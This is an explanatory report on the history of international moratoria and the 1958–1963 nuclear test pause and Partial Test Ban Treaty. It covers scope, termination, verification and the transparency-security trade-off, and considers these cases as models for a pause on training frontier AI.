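# International moratoria and test bans as models for pausing frontier AI

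## What an international moratorium is

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional halt to an activity. The word comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could give debtors more time to pay, and lawyers have since extended it to the suspension of weapons tests, fishing, drilling and laboratory work. A moratorium is international when several states, or people working in several states, stop at the same time. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, resumed in 1961 after talks had stalled, and in 1963 agreed to a treaty that allowed only underground tests. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero. The states that govern Antarctica closed the continent to mining in 1991, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration on human cloning. Each was an attempt to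 stop an activity without abolishing the weapon, industry or science behind it. A pause in training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would be another such attempt, and much of the evidence on how it might go comes from these earlier moratoria.

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve moratoria, seven from diplomacy and five from biomedical research, to examine whether a moratorium would help with climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. Scholars had previously written little about moratoria as a class, and no earlier study had drawn on more than two cases.

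### Moratorium, ban and regulation

Under a moratorium, an activity stops but its future remains undecided. It may later be banned, resume as before or resume under new controls. A ban is meant to be permanent, while regulation lets the activity continue under conditions. The parties to a moratorium usually keep their rights while it lasts. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, seven states with territorial claims gave none of them up. The parties agreed only not to make new claims or enlarge existing ones while the treaty was in force.

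A halt's name is a poor guide to which of these it is. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for several years before 2004. Most observers considered this a moratorium, but the EU's lawyers told a World Trade Organization panel that no moratorium had ever existed. One environmental group campaigning against climate engineering has used "ban" and "moratorium" interchangeably. People commonly call the halt on Antarctic mining a ban, but Herzog and Parson count it as a moratorium because its text provides for a review after fifty years. They classify a halt as a moratorium if at least some of the people who pushed for it meant it to be conditional or limited in time.

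Moratoria also vary in legal force. Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron (2025), in *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area?*, note that one state may declare a moratorium alone or many may agree on one, and that it may or may not be legally binding. The term is narrower in arms control. Simon Cleobury, writing in 2024 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes an arms control moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of some military activity. The commitment is politically but not legally binding, and the state can revoke it at any time. He adds that a state acting alone rarely gives others a way to verify the suspension.

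Singh and colleagues also adopt a distinction between moratoria that freeze a situation and moratoria that reverse one. The Antarctic parties froze their territorial claims, while the whaling commission reversed a trade more than a century old. Reversal is harder on the people who make their living from the activity and causes more political disruption, because it takes something away from an industry that already has workers, investors and allies in government.

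### Scope, actors and termination condition

Anyone drafting a moratorium has three things to settle, on Herzog and Parson's account: its scope, its actors and its termination condition.

The scope of a moratorium is what it stops and what it still allows. Sometimes the limits can be drawn on a map. When the United States and Mexico divided a patch of deep seabed in the Gulf of Mexico in 2000, they agreed not to drill within 1.4 nautical miles of the new boundary on either side, so that neither could drain a shared oil reservoir before they had settled how to divide it. Scope is harder to define when the activity is a matter of degree. Proposals to suspend climate engineering have tried to separate dangerous interventions from harmless research by the size, intensity or purpose of the experiment. Herzog and Parson found that the proposals based on purpose gave little guidance on how to apply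 the distinction. Parson and the physicist David Keith had suggested two thresholds, a high one above which everything stops and a much lower one below which research may go ahead, leaving the rules for the range between them to be decided later.

A ban can fail because its scope is too broad or too narrow. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, a bill in the US Senate would have made it a crime to create human embryos with the same technique for any purpose. Drug companies and medical bodies campaigned against the bill, and a filibuster stopped it. Legislatures elsewhere passed narrower laws, and scientists later developed methods that those laws did not cover.

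A moratorium's actors are those who adopt it and those it binds. These may be the same people, as when researchers agree among themselves to hold off on some work. They then have little but persuasion to make one another comply. An outside authority, such as a government or a funding agency, can also use funding and law.

The termination condition is the date, event or vote that ends the moratorium. A date is the simplest. An event might be a finding that some risk is under control, and a vote leaves the matter to a later meeting. Drafters can also combine them. In a 2018 agreement on the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean, which entered into force in 2021, nine states and the European Union agreed not to fish there commercially for sixteen years, with automatic five-year extensions unless a party objects. The default matters because it can let a minority end a moratorium or prolong it.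 A single objector can stop the Arctic renewal, whereas changing a catch limit in the International Whaling Commission takes three-quarters of the votes, so a minority can keep the halt in place.

### Three purposes

Herzog and Parson sort their cases by what the people who wanted the moratorium hoped to get from it.

A risk-management moratorium provides time to study a danger. It suits an activity that is expanding quickly, that may cause severe harm, and that nobody yet knows how to control. The suspension has to be collective because if only one laboratory stopped, the others would carry on. It must cover the dangerous work but allow research into how dangerous that work is. The people doing the work often support such a halt, perhaps because they share the worry or expect governments to impose something worse if they do nothing.

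Others think the activity is wrong in itself, so no safety finding could settle the matter for them. They see a moratorium as a partial victory on the way to a ban. Herzog and Parson call this a principled-conflict moratorium and conjecture that insiders will never support one. Opponents want the moratorium to cover as much as possible and to be as hard as possible to lift, while practitioners want the reverse. Of the twelve cases, only the long suspension of US federal funding for research on human embryos and fetuses is purely of this type.

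A bargaining moratorium helps states that are negotiating or might negotiate. Each is tempted to do something that would wreck the talks, such as test a weapon, drill into a shared reservoir, or build a base to support a territorial claim. A mutual promise to refrain removes that temptation while they talk. It can also postpone a dispute that nobody can yet resolve, as the Antarctic parties did with their claims, and the dispute may fade if it is postponed for long enough.

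Seven of the twelve cases each fit a single type. Of the four agreements named at the start, Herzog and Parson put only nuclear testing in this group, as a bargaining case. Even that looks a little too neat, since by their own account the atmospheric tests of the 1950s set off public calls around the world to stop. Whaling and cloning combine worry about risk with moral objection. Antarctic mining has some of all three types, because the moratorium was shaped by opponents of mining in principle, states worried about environmental damage, and states that wanted to keep a future share of the minerals.

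Supporters of a moratorium often have different motives. Principled opponents of an activity usually settle for a moratorium because they lack the votes for a ban and need allies who care about something else, most often risk. The coalition then sets up a scientific assessment to satisfy those allies, but the findings cannot sway members who never objected on scientific grounds. In 1990, the International Whaling Commission's own scientists reported that some whale stocks could bear a limited catch, and the commission kept its moratorium.

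### How two moratoria ended

The usual example of a pause that worked comes from biology. In 1972 researchers published the first successful experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for cutting genetic material from one organism and joining it to that of another. Some of their colleagues feared that altered organisms might escape from the laboratory. Participants at a 1973 conference raised the concern with the US National Academy of Sciences, and in July 1974 a committee of about a dozen eminent scientists called on researchers worldwide to voluntarily postpone two types of experiment. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading.

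Even the researchers who thought the danger was exaggerated complied with the pause, according to Herzog and Parson. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar in California. They graded experiments by estimated risk, matched each grade to safety measures that laboratories already used for highly infectious agents, and lifted the pause for everything except work with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and cultures larger than ten litres. A minority objected strongly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines had no legal force outside federally funded work, but most private biotechnology firms followed them too, partly to prevent stricter bills in Congress. Within months the NIH began to relax the rules, as evidence grew that the scientists at Asilomar had overestimated the risks.

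Much of this success came from the nature of the problem. The feared accident was an escape from a laboratory, which people could study and guard against without running the suspended experiments. There were few enough researchers that a colleague's disapproval mattered, and holding off for some months only delayed their work. A later pause in biology went less well. In January 2012, thirty-nine leading influenza researchers suspended work that made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between mammals, at first for sixty days. A year later, the same researchers declared the pause over in countries with approved guidelines, although US officials had not finished the risk assessment they had called for. Critics saw this as insiders excusing themselves, and US funding agencies later imposed a broader moratorium.

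Countries began dumping radioactive waste at sea in the 1940s. The London Convention of 1972 banned dumping the most radioactive material but did not ban dumping low-level waste, which most scientists thought did little harm. In 1978 Greenpeace began campaigning against all radioactive dumping, and it won over several governments, including Spain and the Nordic states. In 1983 the parties to the convention adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping any radioactive material, to last until they received an expert assessment in 1985.

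The experts reached no conclusion. The parties extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed a new panel to report by 1993, with instructions to consider the politics and economics of dumping as well as the science. After six years of work, the panel had found no evidence of significant harm, but it also made general remarks on the importance of protecting the sea, and both sides quoted it.

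Pressure on governments brought about a permanent ban after the assessments had failed to. The United Kingdom had intended to go on dumping until its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. Japan and the United States came to support a permanent ban. The Soviet Union had maintained that it had not dumped waste and did not plan to, but a 1993 report revealed that it had done so routinely. That October, Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. Its environment minister correctly told Greenpeace that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it. A few weeks later, the parties amended the convention to ban all radioactive dumping, with a review every twenty-five years. Five states abstained, including Russia and the United Kingdom, and none voted against. Russia came to support the ban after Japan promised to help pay for a processing plant, and formally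 accepted it in 2005.

### Detectable and durable

The dumping case shows the difference between detectability and durability, which people tend to confuse when they ask whether a moratorium "works". A halted activity is detectable if outsiders can discover a breach soon enough to respond, and a restraint is durable if the activity stays stopped, whether or not the legal rule survives.

Soviet dumping was not detectable in practice, since it continued for years while the Soviet Union denied it. Other countries still held back enough for the moratorium to become a ban, probably because they had little to fear from secret dumping. A state that dumps its waste in the ocean saves the cost of treating it on land but gains no power over its neighbours, so the United Kingdom and Japan could stop without being sure that the Soviet Union had. A moratorium on weapons, by contrast, carries the danger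 of breakout, in which one party resumes the halted activity, secretly or openly, to gain a lead before the others can respond.

A moratorium's legal status does not always match what states do. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but nearly every nuclear-armed state has refrained from testing for decades. The whaling moratorium remains formally in place, but a few states have continued whaling.

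### Why checking can itself be the obstacle

Verification is how parties judge whether others are complying. A state can use national technical means (its own remote monitoring by satellite, seismometer or air sampling) or request an on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the place where it suspects a breach. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often refuse more inspection, even though it could reduce mistrust.

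Two rivals that both arm end up in roughly the position an agreement could have given them, but with less money, so both should prefer the agreement. The usual explanation for why they arm anyway is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. They argue that states are deterred from doing so because inspectors sent to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement must therefore expose enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage worth breaking the agreement for. When this transparency-security trade-off is severe, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

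Their model makes the first requirement exact. One state, B, may secretly try to arm. Each attempt costs it *k* and succeeds with probability λ. The other state, A, catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. The two together save an amount *S* by having a deal instead of the arms race or war that would follow its collapse. B would get *W* from a conflict fought with its new weapons and *V* if the deal broke down without them, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. If A relies only on its own intelligence, a deal is possible when

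δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapons appear or because A catches the attempt, multiplied by the most that B can forfeit. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating. Suppose that cheating costs almost nothing and that one attempt in ten succeeds. If the prize *W* − *V* is five times the savings *S*, A must catch at least 44 per cent of failed attempts. If the prize is ten times the savings, A must catch all of them, and if it is any larger, no monitoring is good enough.

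B can raise τ by opening its territory. In the model, this may also worsen B's prospects in a conflict and improve A's, which makes the second requirement relevant.

Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three arms competitions that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, while France refused to accept general arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which each could verify by ordinary espionage. The Cold War superpowers mostly confined their agreements to weapons that each could monitor from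 outside.

These are interpretations of motive, and other scholars put more weight on domestic hawks who distrust any agreement. Coe and Vaynman answer that the hawks have influence only because the other side refuses inspections intrusive enough to silence them. That is plausible, but it does not show that such inspections would silence them. The record of signed agreements gives firmer evidence that states agreed more easily where they could monitor from a distance.

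Better instruments may not ease the trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help a state check an agreement, but the same data may help it plan an attack. Technology with both civilian and military uses is also difficult to restrict, because states want to curb the weapon and keep the useful product, and the two may look alike from outside. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree.

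### The terms of an AI pause

AI is such a technology. Developers produce a model, or substantially improve one, in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a mass of examples. The largest models are trained on many thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, each of which is a FLOP. An AI pause here means an agreed temporary halt to training frontier models above some limit, which may be a number of FLOP. It would stop large training runs but could leave inference alone, so people could keep using existing models. Since companies are training such models now, the pause would stop an activity already under way, as the whaling moratorium did.

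### What adopted agreements cannot show

The historical cases here include only measures that states or scientists adopted, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Herzog and Parson chose only moratoria that took effect, leaving out, for instance, the campaigns for worldwide moratoria on the death penalty and on editing the human germ line. They had practical reasons for this, and the choice suits a study of how moratoria work. But such a sample cannot show how likely a proposal is to become an agreement, because it excludes the proposals that failed.

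Many calls for an international moratorium have not led to one. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering. Singh and colleagues list thirty-two states that had called for a pause, moratorium or ban on mining the international seabed by August 2024, when the responsible authority was still negotiating rules under which mining could begin. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each suspended production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, partly in the hope of a treaty, but Cleobury notes that they have not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate one. Successful agreements are also few. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states, but nobody has a comparable count of attempts.

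Matthijs Maas observes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they abandoned. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust without an explosion. Much of this restraint involved no treaty, so a list of treaties misses it, and some of it probably left no public record. Maas finds this only modestly encouraging for AI, because many of the abandoned projects promised no profit until the end and belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, and neither is true of AI.

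## The 1958 testing pause and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty

The pressure to stop nuclear testing came from fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air explosions throw up and the wind spreads. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Bravo, a 1954 American test in the Pacific with the force of fifteen million tons of TNT, alarmed people most. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, where one of the crew died and several others fell seriously ill. Later that year debris from a Soviet test came down on Japan.

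Scientists argued publicly over how much harm the tests did. Linus Pauling, who won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicted many more cancer deaths if testing continued. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted new weapons, replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, denied any effect on health, though its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

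President Eisenhower was interested in halting nuclear tests, partly for the sake of his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954. But the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials believed that testing kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union, and for four years he was unwilling to overrule them.

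### The pause of 1958

The two superpowers disagreed about whether the halt or the controls should come first. The Soviet Union wanted everyone to stop testing and work out the controls afterwards, arguing that inspectors who arrived before a treaty would only help American espionage. The United States wanted the controls settled before it signed anything, because it feared that a closed society could test in secret and pull ahead. In 1957 the Soviet Union gave some ground, offering to accept a moratorium of two or three years and, before any treaty, control posts on its soil, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales 1996).

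On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and the United Kingdom did the same. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and the United States was a few weeks away from starting one. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but he persuaded Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to send scientists to a technical conference in Geneva that summer. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, he promised that the United States would not test for one year unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The year would begin on 31 October, when treaty talks were due to open. Any extension would depend on a control system and on progress in other arms control. All three powers hurried through a last series of tests in September and October and then stopped.

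The pause therefore rested on announcements, since no treaty bound the three governments and none of them could send inspectors to the others. The terms for ending it were also loose. The United States extended its one-year promise to the end of 1959, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, and the pause then continued for another twenty months.

The governments could take this risk partly because most tests still took place in the open air, where other countries would notice them. Underground testing was new. American engineers had turned to it because of fallout, after waiting up to three weeks at a time in 1956 for winds that would keep local contamination within limits. In September 1957 they set off Rainier, the first underground explosion whose debris all stayed in the rock. It was small, at 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT). Debris was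 the best evidence of a test, so containing it made tests harder to detect, and negotiators spent most of the next five years on that problem.

### What outsiders could detect

The Conference of Experts, held in Geneva in July and August 1958, was the first attempt by both sides to agree on what instruments could detect. Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, describes the detection methods one by one.

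Listening posts could detect the pressure wave from a one-kiloton bomb exploded in the air at heights of up to 30 and perhaps 50 kilometres. The explosion also gives off a radio pulse, but beyond about a thousand kilometres the pulse is hard to tell from lightning. The surest evidence is debris, which ground posts two or three thousand kilometres apart would collect five to twenty days after a one-kiloton explosion. If the rough location were known, an aircraft could collect debris within two to five days and fix the time and place of the explosion much more closely. Routine flights over international waters could do much of this sampling without entering any country's airspace.

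Sound carries so well under the sea that instruments could detect even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. Nobody at the conference acknowledged any experience detecting tests at very high altitude or in space, so the discussion of those tests was theoretical. The Soviet scientists favoured satellites that would detect gamma rays and neutrons. The Western scientists wanted to give equal attention to the disturbance an explosion would cause in the upper atmosphere. The conference recommended neither method for the system.

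That left explosions deep underground, where the only signal that reaches distant instruments is a seismic wave. Earthquakes produce the same kind of wave, and about ten a day worldwide produce waves as large as Rainier's.

The experts accepted a single test for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock away in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. Observers needed a clear first movement at five or more stations. They also had to trust the stations, because swapping a few wires could reverse the recorded movement and make an explosion look like an earthquake. The Western scientists therefore refused to rely on existing observatories run by the country under suspicion.

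The number of new stations needed depended on the smallest explosion the system had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The British physicist William Penney suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted it. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be on Soviet territory, each with at least thirty staff.

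The experts estimated that the remaining tenth, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year, would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, so inspectors would have to visit the sites. Each visit meant searching 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Inspectors would look for fresh mine shafts, roads and cables and, as a last resort, drill hundreds of feet down for radioactive rock. The conference did not settle who would order a visit. The West wanted one for every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

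Some American delegates had gone to Geneva believing that the Soviet Union wanted a detection system weak enough to cheat. Scoville thought the conference suggested otherwise, because the Soviet scientists had pressed for a system sensitive enough to catch one-kiloton bombs. He predicted that the Soviet government would openly abandon a moratorium before it would risk being caught in a secret test, and three years later it did openly abandon the moratorium.

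### Hardtack and the big hole

When the talks resumed in January 1959, the American delegation announced that the experts' figures were wrong. The United States had set off eight underground explosions in Nevada the previous October, in the Hardtack II series. Only two produced usable seismic records, but those suggested that a bomb of a given size made a weaker signal than Rainier had implied, so more earthquakes would look like bombs. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

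His estimate went wrong in several places, as Richards and Zavales show with later data. He put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at about 20,000 a year, where the modern figure is about 7,500. He also underrated what the network would pick up. The relation between a bomb's size and its signal was the third weakness. Seismologists of the time used

m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*

where m is seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. Magnitude 4.75 then corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the Nevada site gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*, which makes the same magnitude about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet site, where the rock transmits the waves better, the formula is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, and magnitude 4.75 means only 2.5 kilotons. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes they could not tell from a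 five-kiloton explosion was close to zero.

Romney's errors all made monitoring look harder than it was. Limited data can explain this without bad faith, since he had records from only two or three explosions in one kind of rock. Soviet delegates did not help by refusing to discuss the Hardtack data, saying the Americans had used the wrong model of seismometer. Some of their later objections had substance, such as the one to averaging in readings from distances where signals are naturally weak.

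Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a state could conceal a nuclear test by setting off the bomb inside a very large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In a tight hole, the blast crushes and permanently deforms the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low, so the rock stretches and springs back, and much less of the energy leaves as a seismic wave. Latter thought decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300, which would hide all but the very largest tests.

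An expert panel under Lloyd Berkner, appointed by Eisenhower's science adviser, estimated in March 1959 that a cavity would more likely reduce a bomb's apparent yield by a factor of ten, so that a 20-kiloton bomb would look like a 2-kiloton one. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the principle but gave a factor smaller than 300. Digging the cavity proved difficult. The United States planned one for a test of only 0.1 kilotons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun the cavity, even though it was not trying to hide the digging.

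The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, helped present the theory in Geneva in 1959 and later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned. They asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money working out how to break one. After several meetings they admitted the theory was sound but said nobody had shown it could work.

### How the pause collapsed

Even so, the two sides came close to a deal in the spring of 1960. In February the United States proposed banning every test it thought it could police, including underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that all three powers also observe a moratorium on smaller underground tests. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot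 down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, which ended the chance of agreement at the summit.

France became the fourth nuclear power on 13 February 1960, when it exploded a bomb of 60 to 70 kilotons in Algeria. It had taken no part in the pause and was not obliged to observe it. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the United States of prolonging the talks so that France could take over its allies' weapons research.

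Pressure to resume testing grew in both capitals. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to test again, and in 1961 an expert panel advised President Kennedy to do so if the talks made no timely progress. Soviet officers were pressing Khrushchev too. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin, Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and the first test followed on 1 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever tested, with an estimated yield of 58 megatons.

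The Soviet Union kept negotiating for eighteen months after the French test, which makes it hard to argue, as some historians do, that the test caused the collapse. Richards and Zavales treat both the French tests and Berlin as pretexts. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the diplomatic record, reports that Tsarapkin gave a plainer reason later in 1961. He said the United States was ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let it stay there. A pause that preserves a gap favors the side that is ahead, and Eisenhower's advisers had recommended a test ban in 1958 partly because more testing would erode the American lead.

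Some officials in Washington had suspected secret Soviet tests during the pause, but the Soviet Union broke out of it openly, with a test series so large that it must have been preparing for some time while the talks continued. A panel under Bethe found that the tests had given the Soviet Union sizable gains, including lighter weapons for the same yield. It also found that the Soviet Union had done much of the preliminary research during the pause, which had stopped explosions but not design work.

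The Americans had prepared much less. Their weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, because that might have looked like an intention to break the moratorium. They carried out a small underground test on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. After the three-year pause, the United States and the Soviet Union set off more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and there were more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

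### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators went on arguing about inspections until the summer of 1963. The numbers moved a long way.

| Date | Visits a year to Soviet sites sought by the United States | Visits a year offered by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 20 | No figure |
| Spring 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | Inspections required, number open | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
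| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Part of the confusion was accidental. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing Dean had offered two to four inspections, and on 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it. Khrushchev seems to have felt that he had made a concession and the Americans had then demanded more.

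Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, and Chayes (2021) both give seven as the final American figure. The numbers seven and three also came up in January 1963 in talks about unmanned seismic stations, which both sides called black boxes. The United States thought seven of these on Soviet territory might be enough, but the Soviet Union would accept only three.

By a rough calculation, raising the number of inspections from three to seven a year would have roughly doubled the chance of visiting the site of a secret test. By 1962, research under Project Vela, the seismic programme that the Berkner panel had recommended, suggested that about 10 to 15 events a year in the Soviet Union would be of magnitude 4.75 or more and remain unidentified. If there were fifteen, one of them a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random, seven visits would reach the test 47 per cent of the time and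 three visits 20 per cent. With two secret tests among the fifteen, the chances of reaching at least one rise to 73 and 37 per cent. Inspectors would choose the most suspicious sites, which improves the odds, but they might also visit the right site and find nothing.

Seismologists could not say whether a one-in-five chance of exposure was enough to deter cheating, because that depended on how much the Soviet government would lose if caught and how much it would gain from another small test. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought some uncertainty was worth accepting because a world in which anyone could test was more dangerous. Kennedy was prepared to consider six inspections, or even five. In 1962 a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, judging that tests too small for the proposed system to detect would still let the Soviet Union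 study most of the important principles of weapons design.

The central argument of *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990), is that judging whether the other side is complying is a political problem that instrument readings alone cannot settle. She argues that governments agree on verification when the people who matter at home and abroad want the accord and think the drawbacks of workable checks are acceptable. Agreement is harder to reach because checks designed to catch an adversary encourage both cheating and spying, and because opponents of arms control make the real technical difficulties worse in order to block it. Daley, discussing her work, notes that decoupling could be used in this way. Because the effect was real, an opponent could assume the most convenient geology and call any remaining possibility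 of cheating unacceptable, while a supporter could stress the difficulty of digging the hole unobserved.

Some of the technical worries were genuine. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton bomb called Gnome in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Seismologists as far away as Sweden and Japan recorded it, but its calculated depth was about 130 kilometres, although the bomb was only about 350 metres down. Under the rules then being discussed, it would have been classed as an earthquake. The calculated position was so far off that the real site lay outside the area inspectors could have searched under the Soviet proposal. The direction in which the ground first moved, up or down, also proved unreliable as evidence because background noise often hid it.

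A better way to tell explosions from earthquakes arrived just too late for the 1963 negotiations. Both send waves through the body of the earth and along its surface, but explosions produce much weaker surface waves. American seismologists found that an underground test in the Aleutian Islands measured 3.9 on the surface-wave scale, where an earthquake with equally strong body waves would have measured about 6.1. By the late 1960s, researchers could identify 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes from their depth or their position out at sea, and could sort the rest by comparing the two kinds of wave. Richards and Zavales conclude that seismology then met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network or inspections. Had governments built the network, it would have done about ten times better.

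It is less clear that this would have produced a full ban. Richards and Zavales themselves doubt that the US Senate would have approved one even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. Soviet resistance also went beyond that number. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position", which is an example of Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off. His suspicion of American motives had some basis, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers.

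### The terms of the 1963 treaty

The negotiators broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Eisenhower had proposed a similar partial ban in 1959, and in August 1962 the United States and the United Kingdom offered two draft treaties, a full ban with inspections and a partial ban without them. The Soviet Union rejected both, objecting to the second because it allowed underground testing to continue. The Cuban missile crisis that October made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reach an agreement, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 improved the atmosphere. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a partial ban and, for the first time, did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev ruled out even the two or three inspections he had once offered, so the negotiators turned to the partial draft and finished in ten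 days.

The UK government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964) reproduces the full text, which has five short articles. Under Article I, each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, whether it is a weapon test or for peaceful purposes. The parties also promise not to encourage or take part in such explosions anywhere else, which limits the help they can give an ally.

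Underground explosions remain lawful unless they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state that conducts them. The drafters wanted to stop governments from covering a surface bomb with a little earth and calling the test underground. The rule also lets a neighbouring state detect a possible breach from its own territory, by finding fresh debris in its air. An underground test of any size complies with the treaty if all its debris stays in the rock.

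The treaty has no end date, so by this report's terms it is a ban, though a narrow one. Its preamble commits the parties to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests "for all time". Under Article IV a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". American negotiators wanted this clause as a way out if some other country tested, and gave up a provision allowing peaceful explosions to get it. Amending the treaty is much harder than leaving it, since an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including the three original ones.

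The treaty text provides for no inspectorate, control commission or international monitoring network. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* reports that the parties understood that each could check on the others by national technical means. This was fairly safe for the air and the oceans, where tests produced the pressure waves, debris and underwater sound that the experts had discussed in 1958. Nitze's panel had warned in 1962 that tests in space or in inland waters would be hard to detect, but the governments banned them anyway. They demanded less certainty about a test in space than about one underground in Siberia, which fits Gallagher's argument rather well.

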